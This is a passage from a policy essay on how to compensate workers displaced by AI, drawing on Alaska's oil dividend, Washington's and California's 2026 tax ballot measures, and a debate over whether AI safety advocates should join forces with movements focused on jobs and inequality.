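| Form of help | Why a meritocrat might accept it | What could weaken the case |
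|---|---|---|
| Unemployment benefit | She was not to blame for losing her job | After a year, neighbours may think she has stopped looking |
| Wage for a public job | She works for the money | The job may look pointless |
| Pay while she trains | She is making an effort to recover | There may be no job at the end of the course |
| Dividend to every citizen | She is collecting a return on something she owns | People may not accept that she owns it |

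A wage and paid training both let the bookkeeper show effort, which spectators in the experiments consistently rewarded. Training also appeals to the many Americans who think displaced workers are partly responsible for their own recovery. But if AI can do the work she trains for, the training will not help her, and voters may blame her for failing to find a job that does not exist.

A dividend does not depend on anything the recipient has done. Shareholders collect dividends without working for them, and few people ask whether they tried hard enough. A public fund treats everyone like a shareholder, which may appeal to both egalitarians and people who care about property rights. But paying everyone makes each payment smaller. A budget of $100 billion could pay $20,000 each to 5 million displaced workers, or a little under $300 to every American.

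### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from public wealth since 1982. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution to put part of the state's oil revenue into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The legislature may spend the fund's earnings but not its principal. The fund began with $734,000 and has grown to $91.9 billion, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). It sent $3.8 billion to the state in the latest year, about two-thirds of the revenue that legislators can spend as they choose.

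Alaska residents do not have to work or be poor to qualify for the state's Permanent Fund dividend. The governor's office announced in *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026) that nearly 600,000 of them were due to receive $1,000 each in October 2026, plus a one-off $200 for energy costs. The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, so after 44 years of inflation the 2026 dividend buys far less.

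The dividend would be much larger if the legislature followed the formula in state law. In 2016, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the payment, and the state's Supreme Court ruled the following year that legislators decide the amount annually, as they do with other spending. Under the formula, the 2026 payment would have been about $3,900, according to Keithley (2026) in *PFD cuts leave money on the table*. He puts the total difference at about $1.8 billion and calls it the largest single source of money for the state's current budget.

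Keithley, who campaigns for a full dividend, calls the cut a tax because he sees it as the government withholding income that belongs to residents. People who oppose cuts in welfare benefits rarely call them taxes, so his wording shows what ownership adds to the argument. He also quotes the economist Matthew Berman, who called such cuts "the most regressive tax ever proposed". Each resident loses the same $2,700, whatever her income. A family of four loses $10,800, which is more than a fifth of a $50,000 income but about 2 per cent of a $500,000 income.

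Even so, Alaska's residents, as owners, have not been able to protect their dividend. The state has no personal income tax, so legislators who want to restore the full dividend have to cut services or raise money from residents in some other way. Many people who want a bigger cheque would also dislike a new tax. The state constitution protects the fund itself, but the dividend has no comparable protection.

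A national fund of AI shares would probably face the same pressure. Because Senator Sanders's bill leaves the spending to Congress, a dividend could shrink whenever Congress needed money for something else. An ordinary federal law would also protect the fund's principal less than Alaska's constitution protects the principal of its fund. Alaska's experience suggests that the principal can last for decades if voters put it under constitutional protection, and that the dividend needs separate protection.

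### Washington State votes twice

In 2010, Washington State voted on Initiative 1098, an income tax on individuals earning more than $200,000 and couples earning more than $400,000. A single person with an income of $1 million would have paid $60,000. The measure would also have cut the state's property tax and put the remaining money toward education and health. Early polls showed majority support, but the measure lost by 64 to 36 per cent, according to Ballotpedia's *Washington Income Tax, Initiative 1098 (2010)*.

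Opponents said little about whether the rich deserved their money. Their campaign's message was "We can't trust the politicians in Olympia with an income tax" (Olympia is the state capital). They warned that the legislature would later extend the tax to everyone, and claimed that legislators had taken money out of supposedly dedicated accounts 74 times in ten years. Supporters replied that the measure required a public vote on any change. The governor also promised to veto any extension, but voters who distrusted politicians had little reason to accept that promise.

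Money does not obviously explain the result. The five largest donors in favour, led by a trade union, gave about $4.4 million, while the five largest against gave $840,000. Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, gave $425,000 to the opposition, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon gave $100,000. The top-five figures are not the campaigns' totals, and the opposition may have had many more mid-sized donors.

Sixteen years later the state's voters appeared to accept an income tax. In March 2026 Washington adopted a 9.9 per cent tax on household income above $1 million, and opponents put a repeal on the November ballot. On election night, with 33 of 39 counties reporting, 58.1 per cent had voted to keep the tax, according to OPB's *Washington voters likely to keep ‘millionaires tax’ after election night returns* (2026). Washington voters had rejected taxes on personal or corporate income ten times in the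 previous century.

The tax is due to take effect in 2029 (Young-Flynn, 2026, *WA initiatives saw mixed results, while progress prevailed nationwide*), but it may not survive that long. A lawsuit against it should reach the state Supreme Court in the next year or so. Voters approved an income tax by a wide margin in 1932, but the court struck it down a year later, and that precedent still stands.

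### California's billionaire tax

California voted on a much more ambitious tax on the same day. Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time 5 per cent tax on the wealth of Californians worth more than $1 billion. The health workers' union behind it estimated that it would raise $100 billion, mostly for health care. It lost by 52.8 to 47.2 per cent (Hwang, 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*). Yet most Americans had told YouGov in January that billionaires pay too little tax.

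Opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin and its former chief executive Eric Schmidt were among the large donors to the main opposition committee, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). The opponents' $378 million came to less than 40 cents for every $100 that the tax would have raised. The $100 billion in revenue would have been worth roughly $2,500 to each Californian, spread across services that some would never use. A few people with a great deal to lose can organise more easily than millions who each stand to gain a little.

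The Democratic Party was also divided. Governor Gavin Newsom opposed the tax from early on, warning that it was a bad deal for the state, which depends heavily on income tax from rich residents who might leave. The California Teachers Association and Planned Parenthood's state organisation sided with him, arguing that a one-off tax would not fix the budget. In June the union behind the tax offered to lower the rate to 2 per cent, but Newsom's office refused. So a voter who thought the billionaires had not earned their money could have heard from Democrats she trusted that taxing them was a mistake.

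The defeat left the tax's supporters worse off than before they started. Coalitions usually think about making their own laws last, but here the opponents did so first. Billionaires had put a rival measure, Proposition 42, on the ballot, and it narrowly passed (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026, *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*). It bans future state taxes on people's financial assets, and legislators cannot override it. The union wants to try again in 2028, but voters would now have to lift the ban as well as approve the tax.

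| | Washington, 2010 | Washington, 2026 | California, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the measure taxed | Individual income above $200,000 | Household income above $1 million | Wealth of billionaires |
| What a vote for the tax did | Created it | Kept it | Created it |
| Which side had more money | Supporters, among the top five donors | Supporters, by more than three to one | Opponents, by more than ten to one |
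| Share voting for the tax | 36% | 58% (election night) | 47% |

Several things changed at once between these votes, so it is unclear which mattered most. Washington's 2026 tax reached fewer people than the 2010 version, it was already law, and its supporters had more money. On the same day that Californians rejected the billionaire tax, they made permanent an existing tax increase on incomes above $371,000. Colorado voters adopted a new graduated income tax that rises to 8.4 per cent on income over $1 million. In 2026, legislatures in Hawaii, Maine and Rhode Island also approved new taxes on people with incomes above $1 million.

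High earners' income therefore seems easier to tax than billionaires' assets. Based on beliefs about merit, one would expect the reverse, since most people think a dollar from work is at least as deserved as a dollar from investment. Voters may think billionaires can move their money more easily, or they may have heard little against the income taxes because opponents spent far less fighting them.

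### Money, elites and distrust

AI companies and their investors are preparing for similar fights. Venture capitalists and AI executives fund Leading the Future, a network of political action committees that has reported raising more than $75 million and says it has raised $140 million, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. That is less than half of what opponents spent on one California measure. If a bill to take half of the large AI companies' stock came close to passing, the companies would have a reason to spend far more.

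The wealthy can also influence policy by talking to politicians and running the organisations that politicians consult. The Cornell MBA students, who cared much more about waste than the public did, may well end up in those organisations. A coalition would probably persuade them more easily with evidence that a policy is efficient than with claims that the rich were lucky.

Distrust of government can turn even people who dislike the rich against a tax. Rodemeier and Sun found that distrust held back redistribution among liberals, and it was central to the campaign against Washington's 2010 measure. Economic Opportunity Institute's *What do Washingtonians really think about taxes?* describes focus groups in which participants thought the wealthy could easily afford a wealth tax, but worried that the state would waste the money or that rich people would leave. The institute, which supports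 such taxes, concluded that people who hold all these views at once are very open to persuasion, which means opponents can persuade them too.

One remedy is to promise to spend the revenue on something popular, such as schools. Opponents of Washington's 2010 proposal had a counterargument to that promise, and Alaska's legislature has shown that lawmakers can disregard a formula in ordinary law when they write the budget. A constitutional rule would be more credible, and so would an automatic payment, because residents would notice at once if it stopped. Both make it harder for a government to respond when circumstances change, which is a serious drawback when nobody knows how many jobs AI will displace.

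### Why safety rules have had an easier time

Several states, including California and New York, have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Newsom signed California's law in September 2025, a year before he campaigned against the billionaire tax. None of the high-income taxes that passed in 2026 is specific to AI, and Senator Sanders's stock transfer has little chance of passing a Republican Congress.

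Safety rules have some advantages. Publishing a safety plan costs a company a tiny fraction of what a wealth tax would cost its owners, so the company has less reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on stopping the rule. Like a tax on data centres' electricity, a safety rule avoids the question of what founders deserve. It also does not require voters to trust the government with new money.

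California and New York have Democratic legislatures, so their laws are weak evidence of Republican support. The Senate's 99–1 vote in July 2025 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill is better evidence. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht attributes the vote to popular opposition, which reached senators through conservatives such as Steve Bannon and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn. But senators could agree to let states regulate AI without agreeing on any particular rule, and blocking a bill is usually easier than passing one.

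Some victories for AI safety have also been short-lived. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* lists what experts and officials achieved with little public involvement, including President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, Britain's AI Security Institute and parts of the European Union's AI Act. Donald Trump revoked the executive order on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. The order had no large group of beneficiaries who would object to losing it, as Alaskans do when their dividend shrinks.

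### One movement or two

Advocates of AI safety disagree about whether to join forces with people worried about jobs and inequality. Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing coalitions at the advocacy group Humans First, argues that they must. He told Transformer that the safety movement will never match the industry's money and influence "unless it is allied to constituencies who can lend their power together". He thinks people will protest about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres, and he sees these issues as symptoms of one problem, a few unaccountable billionaires gathering enormous power.

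John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, cares most about the risk that AI will kill everyone, but he thinks advocates have to reach it by "side roads". In a 2025 poll that Transformer cites, every demographic group ranked that risk last among its concerns about AI. A March 2026 protest outside Anthropic's office drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. A 2026 forum post, *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, suggests starting with the demand that everyone have a say in decisions that bind everyone. That argument could suit a broad coalition because it concerns power and doesn't require people to agree on who earned what.

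Leicht opposes building a popular movement. He expects causes such as job losses, inequality and dislike of technology companies to take it over, because they are easier to explain and attract more people. He also argues that safety policy has to change as the technology does, whereas a movement tends to keep its original demands. Supporters can see a dividend or a new job, but they cannot see whether the risk of catastrophe has fallen, so on his argument a joint movement would drift towards distribution.

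He also worries about credibility. The senators who opposed the ban on state laws believed the public anger was genuine, and he thinks they would have discounted it if safety groups had organised it. He would prefer separate, narrower organisations, such as groups for artists concerned about copyright or workers concerned about their jobs, that can support one another bill by bill. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* similarly argues that individual advocates should stop commenting publicly on unrelated subjects such as housing policy. That objection applies less directly to jobs and AI wealth, which are much closer to AI safety than housing is.

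Party politics could make the choice harder. In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht expects Democrats to campaign against AI and large technology companies over jobs, while Republicans defend the economic record and point to growth in blue-collar work. If he is right, a safety movement tied to jobs could come to look Democratic and lose conservatives such as Blackburn. In the polls, though, Republicans were about as likely as Democrats to call protecting workers a priority, so the division he expects is more between party leaders than between their voters.

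The simplest argument for keeping the causes apart is that a joint bill could lose votes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 per cent of voters favour a safety law and 60 per cent favour a public fund of AI shares. Then between 30 and 60 per cent favour both. If everyone who disliked either half of a joint bill voted against it, the bill would do no better than the fund alone, and could do much worse. A joint bill gains votes only if enough people want one half badly and do not mind the other. McCoy is betting that many people worried about their jobs do not mind safety laws. Leicht is betting that too many safety supporters, especially Republicans, would object to redistribution.

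The research on arguments supports Leicht on taxing wealth, because the parties differ most on fairness and Sanders's name alone lowered Republican support for the stock fund. It supports McCoy more on protecting workers, where the parties already agree. A safety group would therefore risk less Republican support by backing paid retraining or advance notice of layoffs than by backing a tax on billionaires. Neither McCoy nor Leicht tests this directly, for example by asking some voters about a safety bill and others about the same bill with help for workers or a wealth tax attached.
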